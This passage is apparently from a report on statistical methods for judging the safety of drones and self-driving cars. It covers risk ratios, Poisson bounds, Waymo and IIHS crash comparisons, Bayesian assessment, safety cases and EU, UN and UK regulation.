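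These were prototypes, and the final version may behave differently.

### When errors cancel in a ratio

Engineers need to know how often aircraft meet to predict the number of NMACs per flight hour, but not to calculate the risk ratio. If real encounters of every type are ten times as common as the model assumes, NMACs with and without the system both rise tenfold, and the ratio stays the same.

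The errors do not cancel if they mainly affect encounters the system handles badly. The overall ratio is an average of the ratios for each type of encounter, weighted by that type's share of the NMACs that would happen without the system. Suppose 990 of 1,000 such NMACs come from ordinary encounters, where the system prevents 98%, and 10 come from steep climbs, where it prevents half.

| Real traffic compared with the model | NMACs without system | NMACs with system | Risk ratio |
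|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1,000 | 24.8 | 0.025 |
| All encounters ten times as common | 10,000 | 248 | 0.025 |
| Only steep climbs ten times as common | 1,090 | 69.8 | 0.064 |

In the last row, the risk ratio is more than two and a half times what the model predicts, although NMACs without the system rise by only 9%. Comparing the model with traffic from before the system was introduced would probably not reveal the error.

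The error can change which system looks better. Suppose an older system fails to prevent 3% of NMACs in ordinary encounters and 30% in steep climbs. Under the model's assumptions, the older system leaves 32.7 NMACs and the new one leaves 24.8. If steep climbs are ten times as common as the model assumes, the older system leaves 59.7 and the new one leaves 69.8.

Errors in assumptions about how pilots respond to advisories do not cancel, because they affect only the simulation with the system, the only one in which advisories are issued.

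### Risk to people on the ground

A drone can also fail and fall on someone. There is no second aircraft here and usually no "without" case to divide by, so engineers estimate an absolute rate. A Monte Carlo descent model draws a point on the route, a type of failure, the drone's speed and the wind, then simulates the fall. A drone that loses one motor may drop almost straight down, while a fixed-wing drone without power may glide for a kilometre. After N simulated falls, the estimate is

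expected casualties per flight hour = λ × (1/N) Σ dᵢ Aᵢ hᵢ

Here λ is the number of times the drone loses control per flight hour, dᵢ is the density of people where fall i ends, Aᵢ is the area the drone strikes, and hᵢ is the probability that it seriously injures or kills a person in that area. Buildings reduce hᵢ by sheltering people.

Suppose 90% of a drone's falls end in farmland with 50 people per square kilometre and 10% in a suburb with 3,000. The average density is then 345 people per square kilometre. If the drone strikes 10 square metres and harms half of the people there, each fall causes 0.0017 casualties on average. If it loses control once per 10,000 flight hours, it causes an average of one casualty per 5.8 million flight hours.

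If one fall in 1,000 ends in a festival crowd with one person per square metre, the average density rises by 1,000 people per square kilometre and the risk nearly quadruples. A study with 500 simulated falls would probably miss the crowd. Even an unlimited number of simulated falls would miss it if the population map came from a census, which counts people where they live.

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for deciding whether to authorise a drone flight, starts instead from a *target level of safety*, the highest acceptable rate of harm, and derives how reliable the operation must be. With a target of one casualty per million flight hours, the drone in the example could lose control at most once in about 1,700 hours without the festival and once in about 6,700 hours with it. In practice, SORA sorts operations into classes according to the drone and the people below,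 and sets stricter requirements for riskier classes, so an operator doesn't have to run a descent model for every flight.

For collisions in the air, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) uses a risk ratio based on near mid-air collisions (NMACs). *Towards a Quantitative Approach for Determining DAA System Risk Ratio* criticises Canadian guidance for not defining the volume of air that a drone's system has to protect. Each developer could choose its own volume, so two systems with the same stated ratio might offer different protection.

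### Comparison with road driving

Collision avoidance in the air is a smaller problem than driving. Most encounters involve one other aircraft, and the airliner version's decision table needed only five variables, while the model of human driving that O'Kelly and colleagues used had 404 parameters. An aircraft also has a simple "without" case, because it can fly the same encounter with the system switched off. A self-driving car cannot drive with its software switched off, so a comparable ratio for cars needs a model of a human driver, which brings in the difficulties described in the previous section.

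The aviation industry also shares its evidence. Many encounter models are public, and standards committees discuss tests by independent groups as well as by the designers. Every time TCAS or ACAS X tells a pilot to manoeuvre, it broadcasts a report. Regulators and researchers can collect these reports and compare the system's behaviour in real traffic with the simulations.

These advantages are weaker for drones. Underhill and Weinert (2021), in *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes*, explain that the original US models covered flight above 500 feet and were not enough to assess small drones flying lower. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) describes a more basic problem with encounters between two drones. Drones did not yet routinely fly beyond their operators' sight, so there was no such traffic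 to record. Engineers can instead build a model from maps, planned routes and expert judgement, but they can't check it against real encounters until such flights begin.

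## What driven miles can show

Because a self-driving car cannot drive without its software, its developer compares its real crash rate with a *benchmark rate*, the human crash rate on comparable roads under the same definition of a crash. The statistics are simple when crashes are common but much harder for deaths, because human drivers in the United States travel nearly 100 million miles for each one.

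### The Poisson model and the rule of three

Suppose a fleet crashes at a constant average rate of λ per mile, and one crash makes another neither more nor less likely. Divide m miles of driving into N short stretches, each with a crash probability of λm/N. The probability of no crash at all is (1 − λm/N)^N, which approaches e^(−λm) as the stretches get shorter. The number of crashes K follows a Poisson distribution:

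P(K = k) = e^(−λm) (λm)^k / k!

If the expected number of crashes λm is 3, the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or about 5%. Driving m miles without a crash therefore supports 95% confidence that a fleet's crash rate is below about 3/m per mile. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 95% confidence means that a fleet with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a crash, not that the claim has a 95% probability of being true.

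When crashes have occurred, the upper limit is the crash rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. At that rate, the expected number of crashes over the same miles is 4.74 if one was observed, 6.30 if two were and 7.75 if three were.

### RAND's 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Americans had died at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

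2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles

without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, showing that they are safer would take about 5 billion miles by RAND's method. Over that distance, human drivers would cause 54 deaths and the cars about 43. Even then, the test would detect the improvement no more than about half the time, because chance often pushes the count above 43.

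*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this and similar estimates for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. With three crashes, for instance, the bell-curve interval runs from −0.4 to 6.4, which includes impossible negative values. The criticism does not apply to the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact probability of seeing no deaths.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo has since gathered most of its evidence by carrying passengers, so the public has borne any risk in the meantime.

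### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million *rider-only miles*, with no human driver in the vehicle, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. The counts in the table are approximate, calculated from Waymo's percentages and its estimates of crashes avoided. The intervals are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly.

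| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The percentages for individual cities imply that one of the three most serious crashes happened in Phoenix and two in the San Francisco area. An exact Poisson interval for a count of three runs from 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing both ends by the 58 expected crashes gives 1% to 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%.

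Three crashes are too few to measure Waymo's own rate precisely, since the upper end of the interval is 14 times the lower end, but they are enough to show that the rate is far below the benchmark. Even at the upper end, 8.77 crashes, human drivers would have matched Waymo only if the benchmark were more than six times too high.

The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the predicted 169, and this type now makes up almost half of its injury crashes. Head-on crashes that set off an airbag were too rare to show a difference, with nine compared with a predicted 13.

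The percentages in Waymo's previous release, which covered driving through March 2026, also imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, so the next 50.7 million miles seem to have added none. The latest count may still rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown until the report arrives.

### Why 275 million miles does not settle the fatality question

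Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, so the fleet must have passed 275 million early in July. But fatal crashes involving Waymo cars have occurred, and RAND's figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. A crash in which somebody else ran into the Waymo car counts too, because the human figure also ignores fault. The distance required grows with each death:

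| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. It includes them in its count of serious crashes, so at most three of the crashes in that count were fatal. The company acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths.

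The national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is also the wrong benchmark for Waymo. It covers all roads, including motorways and rural highways, and all vehicles, including lorries and motorcycles. Kalra and Paddock point out that motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate, so leaving them out would lower the benchmark and lengthen the test. If human drivers on Waymo's streets cause deaths at half the national rate, the test would require 550 million miles without a death. The rate also counts people killed, so a crash that kills two people counts twice.

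Serious injuries give some indirect evidence about deaths. A fleet that has 95% fewer serious crashes probably has fewer fatal ones too, since many of the same conditions cause both, but the two need not fall by the same proportion. A rare software fault that made the car drive into something at full speed could cause deaths while hardly changing the number of injuries.

### The Insurance Institute's count

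The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit that crash-tests new cars, published its own comparison in July 2026. It used the crash reports that companies must send to the federal road-safety regulator, covering July 2021 to December 2024.

The companies had to report even trivial contact, while people tell the police mainly about larger crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers first removed duplicates and kept only real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, which left 736. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. For example, they counted a deployed airbag as reportable, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. They judged 22% of the 736 to be reportable, including 64 that involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

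Waymo's cars had 64 counted crashes in about 50 million miles without a driver, or 1.3 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate. Sampling error gives that reduction a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 75%. The interval does not cover errors of judgement in sorting the crashes. For Waymo's true rate to equal the human one, the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 136 of its crashes.

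| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |

Waymo had only begun limited operation in Austin in 2024, and IIHS describes the sample there as relatively small. If the Austin figure came from four crashes, for example, its 95% interval would run from 72% below the human rate to 166% above it. That range would include both the Los Angeles result and a crash rate much higher than that of human drivers. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes there, which makes a high crash rate now unlikely.

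The San Francisco result is harder to explain, because Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. The two figures cover different periods and different crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller reduction may reflect inconsistent reporting of crashes to the police. If San Francisco drivers report fewer minor collisions than drivers elsewhere, the human crash rate there will look too low and Waymo's advantage too small. For injury crashes in all four cities together, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

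The study also helps to explain why rear-end crashes have fallen least. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the automated cars in the study ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. In many of Waymo's remaining front-to-rear crashes, therefore, another driver probably hit the Waymo car. Waymo's driving may still have played a part, since a car that brakes unexpectedly is easier to hit.

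IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because companies do not have to disclose their mileage, and only Waymo does so voluntarily. It found 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, ten for Zoox and ten for the rest. Zoox's crash rate would be two and a half times the human rate in this study if it had driven a million miles, but a quarter of the human rate if it had driven ten million.

### Disputes over the benchmark

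The largest error in a human benchmark may come from crashes that are never reported to the police. IIHS estimates that these make up around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and corrects its injury benchmark to match, which raises the human rate by nearly half. Without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 700 and the reduction relative to human drivers falls from 82% to 74%, so the result does not depend heavily on the exact correction. Waymo does not correct the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

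Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead if they confuse crashes with vehicles in crashes. Police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in the United States in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles driven, but 3.3 vehicles in crashes. A company's crash rate counts its own vehicles, so it has to be compared with the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make a fleet of average drivers look almost 80% more dangerous than average.

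Location matters even more. Human drivers have 0.39 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles on Waymo's San Francisco routes, compared with 0.10 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore weights the human rate by how many miles its cars drive in each part of a city. This benchmark can change as the service grows. Between the March and June releases, it fell from 0.23 to 0.21 of these crashes per million miles overall, and from 0.44 to 0.39 in San Francisco. Expansion into quieter districts would lower it, though changes in the underlying data could also contribute.

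Waymo cannot adjust its human benchmark for time of day because it has no such breakdown of human mileage. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark is wrong for a fleet that drives a different mix of hours from the public. None of Waymo's cities has much snow, and the comparison leaves out motorways. According to Auto Service World, the IIHS study left them out too. Neither result supports a claim about snow or motorway driving.

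Some Waymo cars have nobody inside to hurt, which might explain part of the fall in injuries. But airbags deploy in empty Waymo cars too, and crashes with a deployed airbag fell by the same 82%.

The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober person in a new car. Waymo cites insurance research covering 25 million miles that addresses the age of the cars. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for cars from model years 2018 to 2021. A similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers would require a record of how many miles they drive, which nobody keeps. Researchers can instead compare the cars with simulated attentive drivers, but those comparisons cover only particular conflicts.

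### Conservative Bayesian inference

RAND's calculation leaves out evidence gathered before the first mile, such as simulations or tests of the emergency braking system. Bayesian inference can include this evidence in a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible fatality rates that the assessor updates as miles accumulate. But when deaths are very rare, the prior largely determines the answer, and few people could justify every detail of their prior.

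*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than a full prior. The method then uses the prior that gives the least confidence in the claim among all those that fit the stated beliefs. The result is a lower limit on the confidence that anyone with those beliefs should have in the claim.

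In the example, the claim is that the car's fatality rate is no higher than the human rate, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The developer has aimed for a rate a hundred times lower, ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the car achieves it. The assessor does not specify how the remaining 10% of the probability is distributed.

The least favourable prior puts that 10% on a rate just above p. Such a car fails the claim but has the best possible chance of a clean record, so the record does little to expose it. The prior puts the 90% exactly on ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. After n miles without a death, the remaining confidence is

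confidence = θ e^(−εn) / [θ e^(−εn) + (1 − θ) e^(−pn)]

where θ is the initial 90%. After 69 million miles, the good car would still have a clean record with a probability of 99%, and the bad one with a probability of 47%. The confidence is then

(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) = 95%

So 69 million miles are enough, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who started only 10% confident would need 476 million. The saving comes entirely from the initial belief, and 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is a strong belief to hold before road testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. That system would have to prevent almost every fatal mistake, including mistakes that begin when the sensors miss a pedestrian.

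A single death sharply raises the mileage needed to support the same claim, to about 1.56 billion miles. With one death, the likelihood of each rate is multiplied by the rate itself. The least favourable prior then moves the 90% from ε down to the floor, the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, which the example sets at one death per 10¹⁵ miles. A car that good would almost never kill anyone, so the death is overwhelming evidence against that rate. With a floor of one death per 10¹² miles, the claim would take about 920 million miles. The choice of floor made no difference before the death, and evidence for either value is hard to find.

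### New software and new cities

Both calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo pools miles from all its software releases and explains that dividing them would leave too little data for each. The pooled figures show how the service has done so far, but they are weaker evidence about the version on the road today.

At Waymo's current pace, a new software version would drive 20 million miles in about five weeks. If no serious injuries occurred in that time, its rate of serious crashes could still be as high as 0.15 per million miles by the rule of three, not far below the human rate of 0.21. To reach 275 million miles without a death, Waymo would have to leave the software unchanged for well over a year.

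Miles driven by an older version can still count if there is reason to think the new version is no worse, and Zhao and colleagues extend their method to this case. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed above without a death. If the assessor is certain the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further miles. With 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and with 80% confidence, about 170 million. The same mathematics applies to moving an unchanged car to another city.

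The last figure exceeds the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor's strong initial belief applied to the old version. Only the weaker claim of "probably no worse" connects that belief to the new version. A developer with separate evidence that the new version meets the goal should include it as well.

Steady improvement over past releases is not enough to show that the next one is no worse. One bad update can raise the failure rate sharply, and a trend fitted to earlier versions will not reflect the increase until failures appear.

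### Crashes that share a cause

The Poisson model also assumes that crashes happen independently. Self-driving cars share software, so one fault can cause several crashes before anyone fixes it. If 50 crashes came from ten faults that each caused five, the count is only about as informative as ten independent crashes. Its relative error is 1/√10, or 32%, compared with 14% for 50 independent crashes.

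A record without crashes is also weaker evidence when crashes cluster. If crashes always came in groups of five, 275 million miles without a crash would put the upper limit on the crash rate at three groups, or 15 crashes, per 275 million miles. This is five times the limit that the rule of three gives for independent crashes.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined dependence in a program that checks each planned manoeuvre and decides whether to intervene. When they allowed some doubt about independence, worst-case confidence rose at first as the run without errors grew longer, then fell, eventually to zero. Such a run can mean that the program is good or that an unreliable program has stayed in easy conditions, and once the run is long enough, the most sceptical assessor prefers the second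 explanation.

Their main subject was missing detail in the records. The program can make two kinds of mistake, intervening when there is no danger and failing to intervene when there is. A log may record a mistake without recording which kind it was. If the program made no mistakes, the missing detail does not affect the calculation.

After a program's first mistake, taking account of the type of mistake can enormously change how much further evidence an assessor needs. In one example, the program makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. To restore 95% confidence, an assessor who takes account of the type needs about ten trillion further correct decisions, while an assessor whose log leaves it out needs about a thousandth as many. The first assessor needs more because a good program might almost never make this particular mistake, in which case making it is strong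 evidence that the program is bad.

The second assessor also uses a worst-case method but reaches a far more optimistic conclusion. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper does not convert decisions into miles or crashes, but the example shows that "worst case" covers only the possibilities included in the model.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so developers would like to estimate one from the other. *Extreme-value theory* offers a formula for this. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which a random quantity exceeds a high threshold u follow approximately a standard curve:

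P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets how quickly the probability falls just beyond the threshold, and ξ determines the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose a car comes within one metre of another vehicle 100 times in 100,000 miles and never touches one. Let y be how far the gap falls below one metre, so that a crash means y = 1. With σ = 0.1 metres, the estimated crash rate depends almost entirely on ξ:

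| ξ | Near misses that end in a crash | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | None | 0 |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.98 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, which is too large to tell the three rows apart. With 10,000, it would fall to about 0.01, and the crash rate would be uncertain by roughly a factor of two, if the formula remained accurate all the way to contact.

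Extrapolating from near misses to crashes assumes that a crash is a more extreme version of a near miss. This is plausible when a car follows too closely or brakes late, but it fails for a fault that has no milder form. If the software does not detect a pedestrian at all, the car does not slow down for her, and whether it hits her depends on where she is. If the car had earlier narrowly missed a pedestrian it did not detect, a log built from its own detections would not include that near miss.

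Test drivers' interventions, known as *disengagements*, are a poor measure of safety. Zhao and colleagues point out that drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger, and sometimes miss a danger that passes by luck. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it more and watch it less closely. Disengagements would then fall partly because the software drives better and partly because drivers notice fewer dangers.

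## Building a safety claim from several kinds of evidence

A fleet drives most of its miles after launch, too late for them to help justify the launch. Simulations and track tests come earlier, but they depend on models that may leave something out. A developer therefore combines several kinds of evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in its *operational design domain*. This domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that the developer intends the system for.

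### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe the parts of a safety case in their argument templates for autonomous systems. A *claim* is a statement about the system, such as "the car stops at red lights". *Evidence* is factual material, such as test results, and an *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. An *assumption* is a claim the developer asserts without justification.

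The claim "the car is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the developer makes it more precise and divides it into smaller claims until evidence bears directly on each one. Each division needs a *side claim* to justify it. For example, a developer who divides city driving into junctions, pedestrians and lane changes has to show that these three cover every danger the car will meet.

Bloomfield and colleagues also record reasons for doubt, called *defeaters*. A video of the car running a red light is a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the claim is false. A discovery that engineers tested the car only at junctions with new, bright lights is an undercutting defeater, because the tests no longer establish the claim, though it may still be true.

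Any remaining doubt lowers confidence in the claim. If a statistical test gives 95% confidence but there is a 10% chance that one of its assumptions is false, the developer can rely on only 85% confidence. Few doubts have a known probability like this. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating overall confidence as a research topic, and in many cases engineers judge that they have dealt with a doubt well enough.

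### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

The older car-safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with harm that occurs without any such fault. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to detect a pedestrian against low sun. Salako and Muhammad describe ISO 21448 as a framework for arguing that such weaknesses do not create unreasonable risk. It calls for measures during design, during testing and once the car is in use.

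ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer can redesign the car to handle a known hazardous scenario, or keep the car away from it. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to address because the developer has to search for them and then argue that few remain.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, concerns the safety case itself. It lists topics and common mistakes that the case must address, and it requires an independent assessment. It also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements the developer uses to detect when a claim in the case may no longer be true. For the claim about red lights, an indicator could be the share of red lights at which the car stopped.

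UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate. A car that meets the standard has a safety case that assessors found sound, and any limit on its crash rate comes from the claims in that case.

### One claim in numbers

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis on city streets by day, in dry weather and at up to 30 mph. Its test cars have driven 5 million miles there with the same software. They had no serious crashes, and the safety drivers never had to prevent one. The company wants to claim with 95% confidence that its taxis will have fewer than 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, which is the human rate Waymo uses as its benchmark. The other numbers in this example are invented.

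The company divides the crash rate R into parts and finds an upper limit for each:

R ≤ e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + e₃f₃ + a + u

Here eᵢ is how often the car meets a dangerous scenario of class i, and fᵢ is the probability that such an encounter ends in a serious crash. The term a covers cases where the assumptions behind a safety rule fail, and u covers causes nobody foresaw.

1. Exposure: the test cars recorded 2,000 urgent cut-ins, 500 pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles and 100 drivers running a red light across the car's path. The Poisson distribution gives an upper limit for each rate.
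2. Failure probability: simulations with importance sampling give an upper limit for each class. For cut-ins it is 4 serious crashes per million encounters. The company multiplies each limit by 5, on the assumption that crashes are at most five times as likely on the road as in the simulator.
3. Rule assumptions: the car keeps a following distance that prevents a collision unless the car ahead stops more abruptly than the rule assumes. This happened three times in the test miles. None of 530 comparable crashes in public records caused a serious injury, which limits the probability of one to 1%.
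4. Unforeseen causes: the test miles contained no serious crash from a cause outside the list, so the rule of three applies, adjusted for the chosen confidence level.

This makes nine upper limits, two for each of the first four rows of the table and one for unforeseen causes. The union bound lets the company divide its permitted 5% chance of error among them, with 0.5% for each of the first eight and 1% for the last.

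| Cause | Occurrences per million miles, at most | Serious crashes per occurrence, at most | Serious crashes per million miles, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent cut-in | 424 | 20 in a million | 0.008 |
| Pedestrian from behind a parked vehicle | 112 | 100 in a million | 0.011 |
| Driver running a red light | 26 | 500 in a million | 0.013 |
| Car ahead stops too abruptly | 2.2 | 1% | 0.022 |
| Unforeseen cause | – | – | 0.92 |
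| Total | | | 0.98 |

The total is more than four times the human rate, so the company can't make its claim, even though its cars had no serious crashes. Unforeseen causes account for 94% of the total, so even if perfect simulations reduced the first three rows to zero, the total would still be 0.94.

The company could have assigned more of the 5% to the largest term. With 4.2% for unforeseen causes and 0.1% for each of the other limits, the total would fall to about 0.7. The company has to choose the split before it sees the data, or it could pick whichever split happened to give the best result.

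Only more driving can bring the total below 0.21. If the other rows stay the same, the company needs about 30 million miles without an unforeseen serious crash. By the rule of three, about 14 million miles without a serious crash of any kind would support the same claim directly. Dividing the risk into scenarios therefore doesn't reduce the mileage needed, but it does identify which known hazards contribute most, and it lets the company reuse some evidence after a change. For instance, if an update affects only how the car responds to cut-ins, the measured frequency of red-light runners is still valid.

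The factor of 5 for simulator error is an assumption, not one of the nine limits, and the 95% holds only if that assumption is true. If the right factor were 50, the three scenario classes alone could produce 0.33 serious crashes per million miles, which is more than the whole target.

The division into classes needs a side claim too. If two classes overlap, the calculation counts some crashes twice, so the total is too high but still valid. Crashes that fit none of the classes belong under unforeseen causes, and a developer who omits that row assumes the list is complete.

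### The European Union's fatality figure

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A footnote gives a suggested figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours.

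At an average of 25 mph, this is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet meets it, the fleet would have to drive

2.996 / (0.4 × 10⁻⁸) = about 750 million miles

without a death. The equivalent in time is 30 million hours at any speed. Because the limit is per hour, it is stricter per mile for faster vehicles. At 50 mph it allows 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and at 10 mph it allows 1, close to the US average for all roads.

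The footnote calls the figure indicative, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk. The footnote doesn't specify whether a death counts when someone else caused the crash. The Arizona Daily Star describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. One death that counted would raise the mileage a fleet needs from 750 million to about 1.2 billion miles.

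No manufacturer could gather this evidence before launch, or soon afterwards under the EU's current limits. EU rules for small production runs allow up to 1,500 registrations of each type of driverless vehicle per year. If 1,500 cars each drove ten hours a day, they would take about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for unlimited registrations, starting with cars that park themselves, but leaves the fatality figure unchanged.

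Approval therefore depends on other evidence. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management, examine its safety argument and the credibility of its simulations, and test the vehicle in important scenarios. Some of these scenarios have exact requirements. For example, a vehicle without standing or unbelted passengers must avoid hitting a car that cuts in if the time to collision is at least

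v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed, β is the assumed braking of 6 m/s², ρ is a delay of 0.1 seconds, and τ is the 0.3 seconds that the brakes take to reach full force. For a speed difference of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the result is 1.41 seconds. The requirement applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

The requirement applies in all weather, but its braking figure is too high for some roads. On a slippery surface where the tyres allow only 3 m/s², the vehicle would need 2.56 seconds. The manufacturer has to exclude such conditions from the operational design domain or make the vehicle drive more slowly in them.

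The authority's approval means that it accepts the remaining risk for market entry. The manufacturer stays responsible for safety over the system's lifetime.

### The UN regulation and national rules

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. The forum held two votes on identical rules because countries belong to two separate agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle made in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such provision.

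UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. The United Nations' formal notice of 30 July (2026) gives members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. If no more than a fifth object, UN Regulation No. 185 will take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest.

The rules require an audited safety management system, credible test methods, a safety case and monitoring after launch, but they set no maximum crash rate. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, points out that the draft's performance requirements are qualitative. For example, the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision".

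The system also has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, but harder to measure. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they determine this level. They could compare the system with a model driver or assess its behaviour directly, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same requirement by different measures. Officials were still revising the guidance in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

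The UN rules have no automatic legal effect in the United States. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country starts its own process for adopting them and gives written reasons if it cannot. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its regulations. As of March 2026, the country had no federal regulation specifically for automated driving systems. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the general safety standards, and the rules for driverless operation vary by state. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would create a clearer federal framework.

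In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety overall. In 2025 the government planned to have the full authorisation system working in the second half of 2027, with small passenger services starting earlier under permits.

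### When a good average hides a hazard

Some developers have published outlines of their safety cases. In 2021 Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, set out a case whose top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The claims below it cover normal driving, faults, misuse, unavoidable events, continuous improvement and the company's trustworthiness. Waymo described its approach in 2023. Outsiders can see from these outlines which topics a company has considered, but they can't check the argument without the evidence behind it.

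Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, argues that a good average safety record does not excuse specific hazards. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people over ten years, including two children getting off school buses. If a driverless fleet drove the same distance and killed 50 people, including six children getting off school buses, it would halve total deaths but triple deaths in that group. Few people would accept that result, even though the fleet would be safer on average.

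Defenders of driverless cars can reply that if a fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, keeping it off the road until engineers have removed every hazard would lead to more injuries. But a company can often restrict the service only where the hazard arises, for example by avoiding streets near schools at certain hours, and keep most of the benefit while it fixes the problem.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled its driving software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. American drivers generally have to stop for these buses because children may cross the road. The school district in Austin had reported about 20 incidents, several of them after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem.

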